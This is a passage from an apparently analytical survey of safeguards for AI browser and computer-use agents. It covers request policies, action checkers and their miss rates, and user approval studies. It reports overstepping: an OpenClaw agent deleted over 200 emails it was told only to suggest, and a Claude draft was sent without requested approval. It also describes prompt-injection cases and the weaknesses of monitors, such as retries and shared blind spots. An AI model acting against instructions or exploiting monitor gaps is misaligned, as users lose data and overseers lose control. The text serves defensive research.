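A price limit alone would still allow two $46 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow `PlaceOrder` only once. This also guards against the agent's own mistakes, such as ordering the kettle twice because the confirmation page is slow. The second request would fail, whereas data tracking would have allowed both.

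### Choosing the rules for a task

Most users can't write such rules, so ceLLMate has a language model select them from a library that the site's developers or another trusted party has prepared. The model receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the rules. It first names the sites the task needs, then picks the smallest sufficient set of permissions for each site and fills in values such as the $50 limit. The user can correct the selection before the agent starts, and after that only the user can change it.

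In tests with 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each selected the correct rules at least 94% of the time in every category. They did less well when they also had to supply values for the rules. Of 32 such shopping tasks, Claude got both the rules and the values right in 31, GPT-5.1 in 27 and Gemini in 26. A common mistake was leaving out a value that the request only implied. For example, when asked to add a hair dryer to the cart and then change its quantity to three, the models often gave no quantity for the first step.

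If the model leaves out a permission, the task fails. For example, one model that was asked to create a wishlist on Shein and rename it gave permission only to create it. If the model grants too much, the user may not notice, and an attacker can then use the extra permission. The consent screen is the only protection against this second error, so a readable list of permissions matters more here than a few percentage points of accuracy.

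The user also has to name the site. ceLLMate rejects "purchase a coffee maker" because the request doesn't identify a shop, and it grants no access by default. This is safer than Chrome's method of deciding which sites are relevant, but it rules out any task that includes finding the right shop.

### What the ceLLMate tests covered

In a test on GitLab, ceLLMate blocked twelve attack scripts. The test used a handwritten sitemap covering 51 operations on GitLab projects. The agent had the permissions for two harmless tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it, so it could read and write issues. The scripts tried other actions, such as creating access tokens, deleting projects and adding an attacker as a collaborator.

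This is strong evidence that the enforcement works but weaker evidence about attacks in general, because every script needed an action the rules prohibited. The evaluation excludes WASP's Reddit attacks for this reason. Those attacks mostly aim to post phishing or harassing comments, and the user's task may allow posting comments.

In a test of eleven page visits on GitLab, repeated 30 times, ceLLMate increased the total time from 13.93 seconds to 14.94 seconds with 100 sitemap entries (7.25%) and to 16.02 seconds with 300 (15%). A user would barely notice this delay, because an agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model.

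The researchers did not run agents on a broad set of tasks with the rules switched on, so it is unknown how much the rules reduce the number of tasks agents complete. Websites send many requests in the background, and the researchers' example for Amazon has to permit requests to the company's image and advertising servers as well. If a list like this omits a server that the page needs, part of the page may stop working.

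### Harm that stays inside the limits

Limiting which sites an agent can reach can't prevent damage that happens entirely within an allowed site. Zverev and colleagues describe a private message on a social network that tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. The message, the address and the profile all have the same origin, so neither the same-origin policy nor Chrome's lists would separate them. SPIDES's rule about secrets also lets the agent type the address into the profile, so its separate rule about untrusted influence has to stop the change.

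ceLLMate would block the profile change if the user had only asked for a summary of recent messages, since editing a profile would not be among the permissions. But if the user had asked the agent to update the profile, the request would be allowed, and ceLLMate does not judge the text inside it. It also doesn't track whether untrusted content led the agent to make a request. Labels on parts of the page, like those used for masking, can distinguish the stranger's message from the user's own details.

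For the same reason, ceLLMate only partly solves branch steering. It blocks prohibited requests even when a misleading screen prompts them, but such a screen can still make the agent choose a wrong kettle that costs less than $50.

An outdated sitemap causes a different kind of failure. In the Amazon example, the extension reads the total from the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon adds a line for a discount, the fourth line may contain something else, such as the tax, and a $500 order could appear to cost $40. The researchers recommend that sites attach a permanent identifier to the total so that layout changes don't matter. Roesner and Kohlbrenner see the work this requires of web developers as a weakness of the approach.

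Missing sitemap entries are harder to notice than wrong ones. ceLLMate blocks unrelated sites by default, but where a site's sitemap is incomplete, the agent is only as protected as it would be without ceLLMate. If a shop added a one-click purchase button with a new address and forgot to list it, the $50 rule would not apply to those purchases. ceLLMate also does not cover WebSockets, connections that stay open so that a page and its server can exchange live updates. Their messages often use formats specific to one site, so an agent working in a shared document might delete a paragraph without sending any request that ceLLMate could interpret using the sitemap.

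These methods cover almost no desktop work. If an agent deletes a folder of family photographs in the file manager, no website receives a request and no origin changes. ceLLMate assumes that the agent can't open local files, change browser settings or use developer tools, and suggests that companies enforce this through Chrome's administrative policies. An agent that needs the whole desktop can't work under those restrictions, so the operating system or the machine it runs on has to limit what it can reach.

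## Checking each action before it runs

Limits on sites and requests don't cover a click in a file manager, and they allow any purchase under the price limit. A checker can cover some of these cases by intercepting each action the agent proposes and deciding whether it fits what the user asked for. The harness carries out the action only if the checker approves.

Judging an action before it runs is harder than judging it afterwards, when the result is on the screen. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, point out that the checker has to predict what the action will do, which may be as difficult as choosing the action. But a later check can't stop a payment or message that has already been sent.

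### An instruction as a formula

Lee and colleagues built VeriSafe Agent, which checks the actions of an agent using phone apps. It uses language models to translate the user's instruction into logic, then relies mainly on ordinary code to test the agent's actions against that logic.

Suppose a user says, "Reserve a table at Rosa today before 7 pm. If there isn't one, do nothing." Adapted from the researchers' own example, the translation would look like this:

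```
R1:  RestaurantInfo(name = "Rosa")
     ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available = true)  →  Reserve

R2:  Reserve ∧ ReserveResult(success = true)                      →  Done

R3:  RestaurantInfo(name = "Rosa")
     ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available ≠ true)  →  Done
```

Each rule is a Horn clause, a list of conditions joined by "and" (∧) that leads to a single conclusion. R1 gives the conditions for making the reservation, and R2 and R3 describe the two ways the task can end. Any value the app has not yet shown is undefined, and a condition on an undefined value is false, so the agent can't reserve a table before it has looked for one.

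The checker also needs to know what a tap will do. For this, the app's developer adds a few lines of code to the important buttons. When the agent taps one, the added code reports the change that the tap would cause, and the button's own code waits for the verdict. The reservation might then go like this:

1. The agent enters "Luna" by mistake and taps "Search". The app reports `name = "Luna"`, which makes a condition false. The checker sends a warning that the name should be "Rosa", and the agent corrects it.
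2. The agent selects 19:30, and the checker warns that the time should be before 19:00. The agent selects 19:30 again. The checker now lets it through, because a warning does not block an action.
3. The agent taps "Reserve" and marks this action as critical. Every condition in R1 must now be true. The time is wrong, so the checker blocks the tap and names the unmet condition. Repeating the tap doesn't help.
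4. The agent changes the time to 18:30, when a table is free, and taps "Reserve" again. The checker approves, and the app sends the reservation.
5. The app reports that the reservation succeeded, which satisfies R2 and ends the task.

For ordinary steps, the checker only gives a warning, because a false condition may be temporary. For example, an agent buying three apples may have to add them one at a time, so the quantity is wrong until it adds the third. The checker also gives the agent a list of the remaining conditions, even when nothing has gone wrong.

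### How well the formula works

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions for 18 apps. Half matched a recorded sequence of actions. In the other half, the researchers had changed a detail so that the recorded actions were wrong. They tested one version of the checker with a stored list of conditions likely to be useful for the instruction, and one without it.

| | No stored conditions | Stored conditions |
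|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, 300 instructions | 94.3% | 98.33% |
| Correct verdicts after a majority vote, 50 hard instructions | 96% | 100% |
| Hard tasks completed, of 25 | 19 | 23 |

The 98.33% corresponds to four false alarms and one missed error. This figure is probably optimistic because the researchers assumed that a suitable list already existed.

Without a checker, the agent completed 10 of the 25 hard tasks. Lee and colleagues also tried two reviewers based on GPT-4o, one that judged actions beforehand and one that judged them afterwards. Neither helped the agent complete any of the 15 tasks it had failed. On the hard instructions, the reviewer that judged actions beforehand wrongly flagged 60% of the correct sequences. Sometimes a reviewer rejected an action and then accepted it when the agent tried again.

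The formula also saves time. The reviewers needed a model's answer for every action, which roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. VeriSafe Agent's delay was nearly constant regardless of the number of steps, because most of it came from the translation. A majority vote makes the checker more accurate but requires repeating the translation.

These tests involved no attackers. The researchers didn't have the source code for most of the apps, so they labelled the screens by hand to imitate the code that developers would add. The results therefore apply to apps whose developers have done this work correctly.

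A wrong translation is more serious than a single bad judgement because it affects the whole task. It may block every correct attempt or approve the same wrong action each time. To reduce this risk, fixed code checks the formula's syntax, a second model translates the formula back into English, and a third compares the result with the original instruction. Subtle errors can remain. In the example, R3 is satisfied as soon as the agent finds one fully booked slot before 19:00, so the agent could check 18:30, find no table and stop, even if there was one at 18:00.

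The system has two other weaknesses, despite using a formula. The agent decides which actions to mark as critical, so if it fails to mark "Reserve", it gets only a warning and can tap again. The checker also compares text by similarity of meaning so that "Jan 01" matches "January 1st", but two restaurants with similar names might also match.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes checks whose failure means the action is definitely wrong from checks that compare the action with an imperfect reference. All the false alarms come from the second kind. A translated instruction is an imperfect reference, even when the code applies it exactly. A checker can avoid some false alarms by abstaining when it is unsure, but then the action goes ahead unchecked.

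### Checkers that use a model's judgement

Most apps do not report what a tap will do, so a checker usually has to work it out from the screen or from a description. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes DeAction, a checker for computer-use agents that uses the screen. DeAction receives the user's request, the current screenshot, the proposed action and a short summary of each earlier step. A quick check approves obviously suitable actions. For the others, a model looks for injected instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the request. If the model rejects the action, it explains why and the agent tries something else.

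Ning and colleagues had people label 2,264 actions by whether each one served the user's request without causing harm. With its best model, DeAction caught 76.8% of the bad actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. It caught about 90% of the actions that followed an attacker's instructions but only 74% of the agent's own harmful mistakes.

A much smaller share of DeAction's alarms would be correct in ordinary use than on this benchmark, where about 44% of the actions were bad. The results imply that DeAction flagged roughly 7% of the good actions. At that rate, if only one action in a hundred were bad, about nine out of ten alarms would be false.

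On 50 tasks chosen because attacks on them often succeed, running DeAction alongside the agent reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 32% to 2% for the open model OpenCUA-72B. Without an attacker, Claude completed 40.7% of OSWorld tasks with DeAction, compared with 42.9% on the public leaderboard. DeAction took an average of 7.2 seconds out of a 28.1-second step.

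Chrome's User Alignment Critic takes the second approach. Parker describes it as a separate model, built with Gemini, that reviews each action after the main model has chosen it. It receives only metadata about the action and, like the gating function for Chrome's origin lists, no raw page content. If the critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback and the main model plans again. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user. The critic and Chrome's separate detector for injected text both rely on a model's judgement, while fixed code handles narrower questions, such as whether a site is on the list of sensitive sites.

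Google has since added two more checkers to Gemini, which it described in *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* in November 2026. *Policy Guardian* inspects commands, scripts, file edits and outgoing requests inside the virtual machine where Gemini works. Fixed rules quickly approve routine operations, while a language model judges unclear or risky ones against the user's request and the session history. It can suggest a safer approach, ask the user or block the command.

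The *Action Safety Agent* covers websites and connected apps. It first tries to block abusive tasks such as spam or bulk purchasing. Then, just before an action that would change something, it compares the original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action. In the kettle errand, this comparison could catch a second order. If the action has real consequences, the agent asks the user to confirm, even if the user has chosen "Always allow". Google doesn't specify which parts follow fixed rules, but comparing a request with an action almost certainly requires a model.

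Neither Parker nor Google gives error rates for any of these three checkers. Anthropic has published error rates for a similar checker in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed lists approve harmless operations and a model reviews the rest. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read.

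On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, this checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. When the checker missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly permit an agent to overwrite the project's history.

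Anthropic could have chosen a different balance between missed dangerous actions and false alarms. The checker's fast first stage missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage reviews the blocked actions and allows most of the harmless ones, but also some dangerous ones. Even at a 0.4% false-alarm rate, an agent that submits 318 harmless actions would have about a 72% chance of having at least one blocked. These false alarms are tolerable only because the agent can usually find another way to continue.

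| Checker | What it sees | What decides | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSafe Agent | Changes reported by the app | Fixed code, using a formula written by a model | A warning or a block, with the unmet conditions |
| DeAction | Request, screenshot, action and summary of earlier steps | A model | An explanation and up to three revisions in the live tests |
| User Alignment Critic | Metadata about the action | A model | Feedback, then possibly the user after repeated failures |
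| Policy Guardian | Commands, scripts, file edits, outgoing requests and session history | Fixed rules, then a model for unclear cases | Feedback, a question to the user or a block |
| Action Safety Agent | Request, steps so far and details of the action | Probably a model, at least in part | A request for confirmation, or a block for abusive tasks |
| Claude Code auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Fixed lists, then a model | A reason, then the user after three rejections in a row or 20 in total |

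Feedback on a rejected action helps an honest agent recover, but it also lets a hijacked agent try again. If a checker had an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful attempt, it would miss at least one of three attempts 27% of the time. It therefore makes sense to stop the agent after a few rejections, as auto mode does.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A checker can approve every action in a sequence and still allow a result that the user has forbidden. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies how this can happen when an agent sets its own goals during a long task.

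In their example, an agent has to find out why a software release failed. It may select a version of the software that nobody has reviewed, and it may direct public traffic to the selected version. But the public must never reach an unreviewed version. Two sequences are possible:

- **Safe:** select the unreviewed version → record a review → direct public traffic to it
- **Unsafe:** select the unreviewed version → direct public traffic to it

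The safe and unsafe sequences end with the same action. A checker that looks only at this action must treat both sequences the same way, so it either blocks the safe one or allows the unsafe one. The unsafe sequence can occur without an attacker. After the first step, the agent might replace its original goal with "get the public site responding", which is easier to achieve if it skips the review.

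Zhu and Wang's system therefore checks new subgoals as well as actions. The user, or a trusted service, first approves a structured contract that specifies which sequences of actions are allowed, which states are forbidden, what resources the agent may use and what it still has to do. Before the agent adopts a subgoal, it must submit every sequence of actions the subgoal might lead to.

Let *s* be the current state, *t* the actions already taken and *K* the set of proposed sequences. *L* is the set of allowed sequences and *B* the set of forbidden states. For every sequence *u* in *K*, and every opening part *v* of *u*, the checker requires

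*tv* ∈ *L* and Post(*s*, *v*) ∩ *B* = ∅

*tv* is the past actions followed by *v*, and Post(*s*, *v*) is the set of states that *v* could lead to. The first condition requires the sequence to be allowed at every point, given what has already happened. The second requires that it never pass through a forbidden state. In the example, the shortcut fails the second condition before any public traffic moves.

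The checker also compares the subgoal's resources and unfinished duties with the contract. It then tests each action again just before the action runs. If the policy or the relevant state has changed since the action was approved, the approval no longer counts. The checker also blocks the action if the result is uncertain.

The comparison used 48 pairs of cases. Each pair had one harmless case and one in which the agent departed from its task. Every method completed all 48 harmless cases. The table shows the results for the other 48.

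| What the check considered | Reached a forbidden state | Stopped in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each action was on a fixed list | 33 | 4 |
| The stated purpose of each action | 33 | 9 |
| The final state | 33, detected afterwards | 4 |
| All past and proposed actions | 0 | 37 |
| The full contract | 0 | 48 |

Considering the whole sequence prevented every forbidden state. The remaining 11 cases broke other parts of the contract, for instance by using more resources than the user had approved or relying on an outdated approval.

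The perfect score shows that the mechanism works on the problems it was designed for. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and no language model had to produce the contracts or subgoals. Checking a subgoal took a median of 84 microseconds, but the work can grow quickly when subgoals are combined. Three subgoals of five actions each can be interleaved in 756,756 ways, even if each subgoal's own actions stay in order. Zhu and Wang's program stops at 4,096 and blocks the request.

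A computer-use agent would also need a way to translate its clicks into actions like "select this version", since the guarantee covers only actions that the software can identify. Existing click checkers leave this problem largely unsolved. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Visual Confused Deputy* that their checker judges each click separately and would miss a harmful series of harmless-looking clicks. DeAction gives its model a summary of the earlier steps but instructs it to judge only the current action.

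### When two layers are better than one

A planner and a checker can both fail on the same attack, as the two layers of auto mode can. Multiplying their miss rates may make the pair look much safer than it is.

Let *A* be the event that an attack makes the planner propose a harmful action, and *M* the event that the checker would miss it. The probability of harm is always

P(harm) = P(*A*) × P(*M* | *A*)

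The second factor is the checker's miss rate on the attacks that have already fooled the planner. It equals the general miss rate P(*M*) only if the errors are independent. Otherwise, writing *a* for P(*A*), *b* for P(*M*) and ρ for the correlation between the errors,

P(harm) = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Suppose an attack fools the planner 5% of the time and the checker misses 10% of harmful actions. If these failures were independent, the probability of harm would be 0.5%. With a correlation of ρ = 0.21 between them, it is about 1.9%, nearly four times as high.

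The value 0.21 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge answers. It was the average correlation between pairs of judges in a group of ten, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A planner and a checker have different jobs, so their correlation could be higher or lower.

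*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, the checker for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Auto-review is a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of Codex that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, 19.03% of 720 attack attempts succeeded when Codex had full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. If the same attacks would have fooled the model in both setups, Auto-review missed about 31% of them. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the current figure may be different.

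In the same evaluation, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, too low to measure how much the checker added.

Using the same model for both jobs makes shared mistakes more likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. But choosing another developer's model may help less than expected. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Hossain and colleagues found especially strong correlations among accurate frontier judges, including some from different companies.

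Shared inputs can cause the same problem even if the models are very different. If an advertisement looks exactly like the shop's "Continue" button, an agent and a checker that both rely on the screenshot may make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues call such a check circular. Their alternative runs outside the agent. It examines a small image of the click's target and, separately, the agent's stated reason, and blocks the click if either examination finds a problem. In 1,040 simulated clicks on professional software, it caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the right ones.

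The checker can use the agent's stated reason to tell a harmful click on a plain "Send" button from a harmless one, since both look the same in the image. But an agent that has misunderstood the screen will honestly give an innocent reason, and the checker then has to rely on the image alone.

If the page changes after the screenshot, the agent and the checker can also both be wrong about where a click will land, even if they read the screenshot correctly. Slower checkers increase this risk by giving the page more time to change. DeAction takes seven seconds on average, while Liu and colleagues' checker takes about 14 milliseconds.

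### What a checker loses by seeing less

A checker that can't see the page, like Chrome's critic, has to rely on a description of the action from another component. Suppose an advertisement fools the main model into proposing a click that it wrongly describes as "Add to Cart". If the critic's metadata repeats that description, the action will look sensible and the critic will approve it. For such mistakes, P(*M* | *A*) could be close to 1, even if the critic is excellent at recognising harmful actions when they are described accurately. Parker doesn't say whether the descriptions come from the main model or the browser, so it is unclear how exposed Chrome is to this problem.

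Ning and colleagues measured how missing context affects DeAction, which performed worst when its history contained only the agent's past actions. Adding old screenshots helped, and short written summaries helped more and took less time. The summaries are also a risk, because a model writes them from screens that may contain an attacker's text.

Anthropic's checker got worse at catching actions that users had not authorised when it could read the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. Anthropic thinks the agent's account may influence the verdict. When the checker saw only the commands, without user messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The version Anthropic chose still can't trace where a value came from. For example, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the checker can't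 determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

Software can fill some of these gaps without showing the checker everything the agent has read. After Apollo Research attacked auto mode, Anthropic gave the checker more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public or contained unsaved work. The checker's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. VeriSafe Agent goes further by taking the restaurant's name from the app rather than from the agent's reading of the screen.

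A browser could similarly give a checker the element under the pointer and the site that will receive the resulting request. An advertiser can label an ad "Add to Cart", so the label alone is weak evidence of what a click will do. Disguising a request to the advertiser's server as one to the shop is much harder.

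## Permissions and confirmations given by the user

Checkers often refer doubtful actions to the user, who should know best what the task was meant to include. This protects the user only if software blocks the action until the user responds, and the user notices when to refuse.

### Telling the agent to ask

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but in the real one it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Yue messaged the agent, ordering it to stop. She wrote afterwards that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

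According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the failure occurred during "compaction", which shortens a long history to fit the amount of text a model can read at once. Dataconomy adds that the large inbox triggered compaction, which removed Yue's safety instruction. If so, the instruction was no longer in the text the model received, and even a model that followed every instruction perfectly could have made the same mistake.

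An enforced confirmation doesn't depend on what the model remembers. When the agent tries to delete an email, the harness holds the command and shows the user a request that the model can't answer. It sends the command to the mail server only after the user approves it. Similarly, a stop button can cut off the harness directly, while a chat message saying "stop" works only if the model acts on it.

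After the incident, Feig argued in *Your OpenClaw agents can empty your inbox and leak your data* that "confirm before acting" is too vague and that users should give instructions they can test. But Yue's actual instruction was already quite specific. Feig's other suggestion, to take away the agent's permission to delete anything, would have saved the emails, but Yue would have had to do all the deleting herself.

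Even an enforced confirmation works only if something triggers it. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) warns that an attacker can make an agent mistake a risky action for a harmless one, so the user never receives a confirmation request. This risk is greater with clicks because their effects are hard to predict.

### How 21 systems handle permissions

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed systems that let each user set permissions, instead of applying one policy to everyone. They began with influential and recent papers and followed the citations, repeating the search between April and early June 2026. They found 30 candidates and removed nine that covered only models without tools, offered no user-level permissions or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed papers, twelve preprints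 and one open-source program.

Some systems appear in more than one group in this table:

| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| How does the user express a permission? | In plain language (6 systems), by choosing from fixed options such as "always" or "never" (5), with security labels (3), in structured rules (2) or as program code (1). Five offer no way to do it. |
| How does this become a rule? | The system uses the user's choice exactly (9), a model predicts the rule from the request or context (7), a model translates what the user wrote (4) or fixed code translates it (2). |
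| What enforces the rule? | Fixed code in 12 systems. Others rely on a model's verdict or on code that a model writes. Three ask the user to judge actions as they arise. |
| Can the user change it later? | Clearly yes in 6, though 2 of these allow changes only between sessions. |

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement. Each appears in 11 or 12 of the systems, but no system has all three. They are hard to combine because the easiest way to express a permission is in ordinary language, such as "don't spend much", which a model must interpret before fixed code can enforce it.

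Prudentia came close to the missing combination. Michael and Roesner judged that Prudentia demands too much of users because it asks them to approve exceptions, although with GPT-5 it rarely needed to ask. Their categories describe how systems work rather than how often users have to intervene, so existing systems may be closer to the missing combination than the count indicates.

Users need to be able to change a permission later because they may choose poorly or their needs may change. Two other systems learn from the user's decisions to allow or deny an action, but the user can't prevent or reverse that learning. Approving one unusual payment could therefore make such a system more likely to allow later payments, even if the user didn't intend that.

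Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Users could generally change permissions more easily than in the research systems, but the settings did not always work as their names implied. When Michael and Roesner set creating email drafts to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, Claude created a draft without asking. In the browser's log, the request was marked as not requiring approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An email draft does little harm, but a user who chooses "Needs approval" would reasonably expect a fixed rule, not a model's guess about whether approval is necessary.

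ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser without asking the user, and the researchers could find no permission settings for that browser. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode did ask before using Gmail, but a permission check on one route into an account doesn't protect the account if the agent can use another route.

### What Duet, Chrome and Gemini ask about

Claude Duet, which Anthropic announced in October 2026, is meant to work while the user is away. It watches connected apps and uses a browser on a cloud computer. The following rules come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* and NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*:

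| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Duet can act without approval | Checking connected apps, preparing briefings, drafting messages |
| The user must approve | Sending potentially sensitive messages, signing documents, deleting files |
| The user must approve every time | Making payments, creating accounts |
| Duet may not act even with approval | Entering someone else's account, trading securities, moving money between bank accounts |

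The two reports differ on messages. Help Net Security limits the approval requirement to potentially sensitive ones, while NDTV Profit describes approval before Duet sends any message. Both agree on the last group, which is unusual because it doesn't depend on the user's attention. If an attacker persuades Duet to move someone's savings and the user taps "approve" without reading, the transfer should still fail. However, Duet also can't make a transfer the user wants.

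Duet could find the kettle overnight, but it would have to wait for the user before paying, even if the user had approved other purchases. The approval card shows the proposed action, where it will go and what it contains. The card is outside the model, so text on a web page can't trigger approval. But NDTV Profit reports that users can't yet watch Duet's browser. A user might notice an unexpected price on the card, but would find it harder to notice that the agent had overlooked a cheaper kettle.

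Chrome asks at fewer points. Parker describes confirmations before the agent opens a sensitive site, before it signs in with a saved password, and before it buys something or sends a message. Only the first clearly relies on a fixed list. For purchases and messages, Parker writes that the agent will "try to pause", and he compares the mechanism to Chrome's other classifiers, which can miss cases. Chrome may also ask the user to complete the step. In Google's example, the agent puts a T-shirt in the cart and then offers a "Take over task" button on the payment page.

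Gemini uses such a takeover for signing in and creating accounts. According to Google, the agent pauses when it reaches a sign-in page or a site prompts it to create an account, and gives the user control of the live cloud browser. The user completes the step and hands the browser back. The user can also step in at any other time to steer or stop the agent.

With a takeover, the user sees the real page instead of a summary, so an agent that has misunderstood the page can't pass its mistake on in an approval request. The user still has to recognise a false sign-in page. The takeover keeps the password from the agent, but once the user hands the browser back, the agent is signed in and can do whatever the session allows, so the confirmations from Gemini's Action Safety Agent still matter.

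### Do people notice a bad request?

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every permission request. Anthropic put the rate at roughly 93% in May 2026, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported 97% in August. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless. A better test is to insert a request that the user should refuse.

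Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the company running the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic reports that the share who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

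Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The human testers had blocked six of the 116 it missed. If they had reviewed everything that auto mode let through, and behaved as they did in the test, they would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. On this evidence, adding routine human approval after a good automatic check gives very little extra safety.

These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic published them when it was about to make auto mode the default, and the testers risked nothing of their own. People might also read a payment request more carefully than a line of code. In real sessions that Anthropic had flagged for analysis, manual approval was more than twice as likely as auto mode to end in a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested. That result doesn't come from an artificial setting, but people who choose different modes may also give the agent different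 work.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied everyday tasks instead. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second saw only the actions that a model had referred to them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

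| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an excessive action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model in the second group referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. The third group did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and later approved the actions when asked. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked only excessive actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

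Some approvals reflected what people wanted. Most people in all three groups were happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still about 32%, 40% and 61%. Yan could not determine why people who had set their own rules were more willing to approve requests. Since they saw only the requests covered by their "ask" rules, part of the difference may come from which people were asked about which actions.

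Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so their impressions would not have revealed the difference in protection. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found, in an initial study of 12 people, that users often let their oversight lapse without realising it.

People also miss deception by an agent that an attacker has compromised. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 participants complete realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, with a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. In some tasks, technical experts were more susceptible than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its results. Like most people who will use agents, these participants had no reason to expect an attack.

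### Whether more prompts make an agent safer

The OpenClaw case supports having at least one enforced prompt, since an agent that deletes 200 emails without asking gives its user no chance to object. But additional prompts don't necessarily add protection. In Anthropic's test, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. Too many prompts can also lead users to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

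Many designers therefore want fewer prompts at better moments. This clearly helps autonomy, as Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. It is less certain that fewer prompts would make users more attentive. Anthropic's testers allowed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect. Fatigue made their performance worse, but it can't explain most of the failures.

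Yan's results suggest the same. The first two groups saw the same seven excessive actions, and the second group blocked slightly fewer of them despite seeing eight fewer requests about other things. It should have blocked more if fewer prompts quickly made people more attentive. However, the difference is small for groups of this size, and an 18-action session is probably too short to cause much fatigue.

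The prompt's content seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests whose danger came partly from earlier steps. For example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called `report.csv` and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a user who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

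Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the user saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
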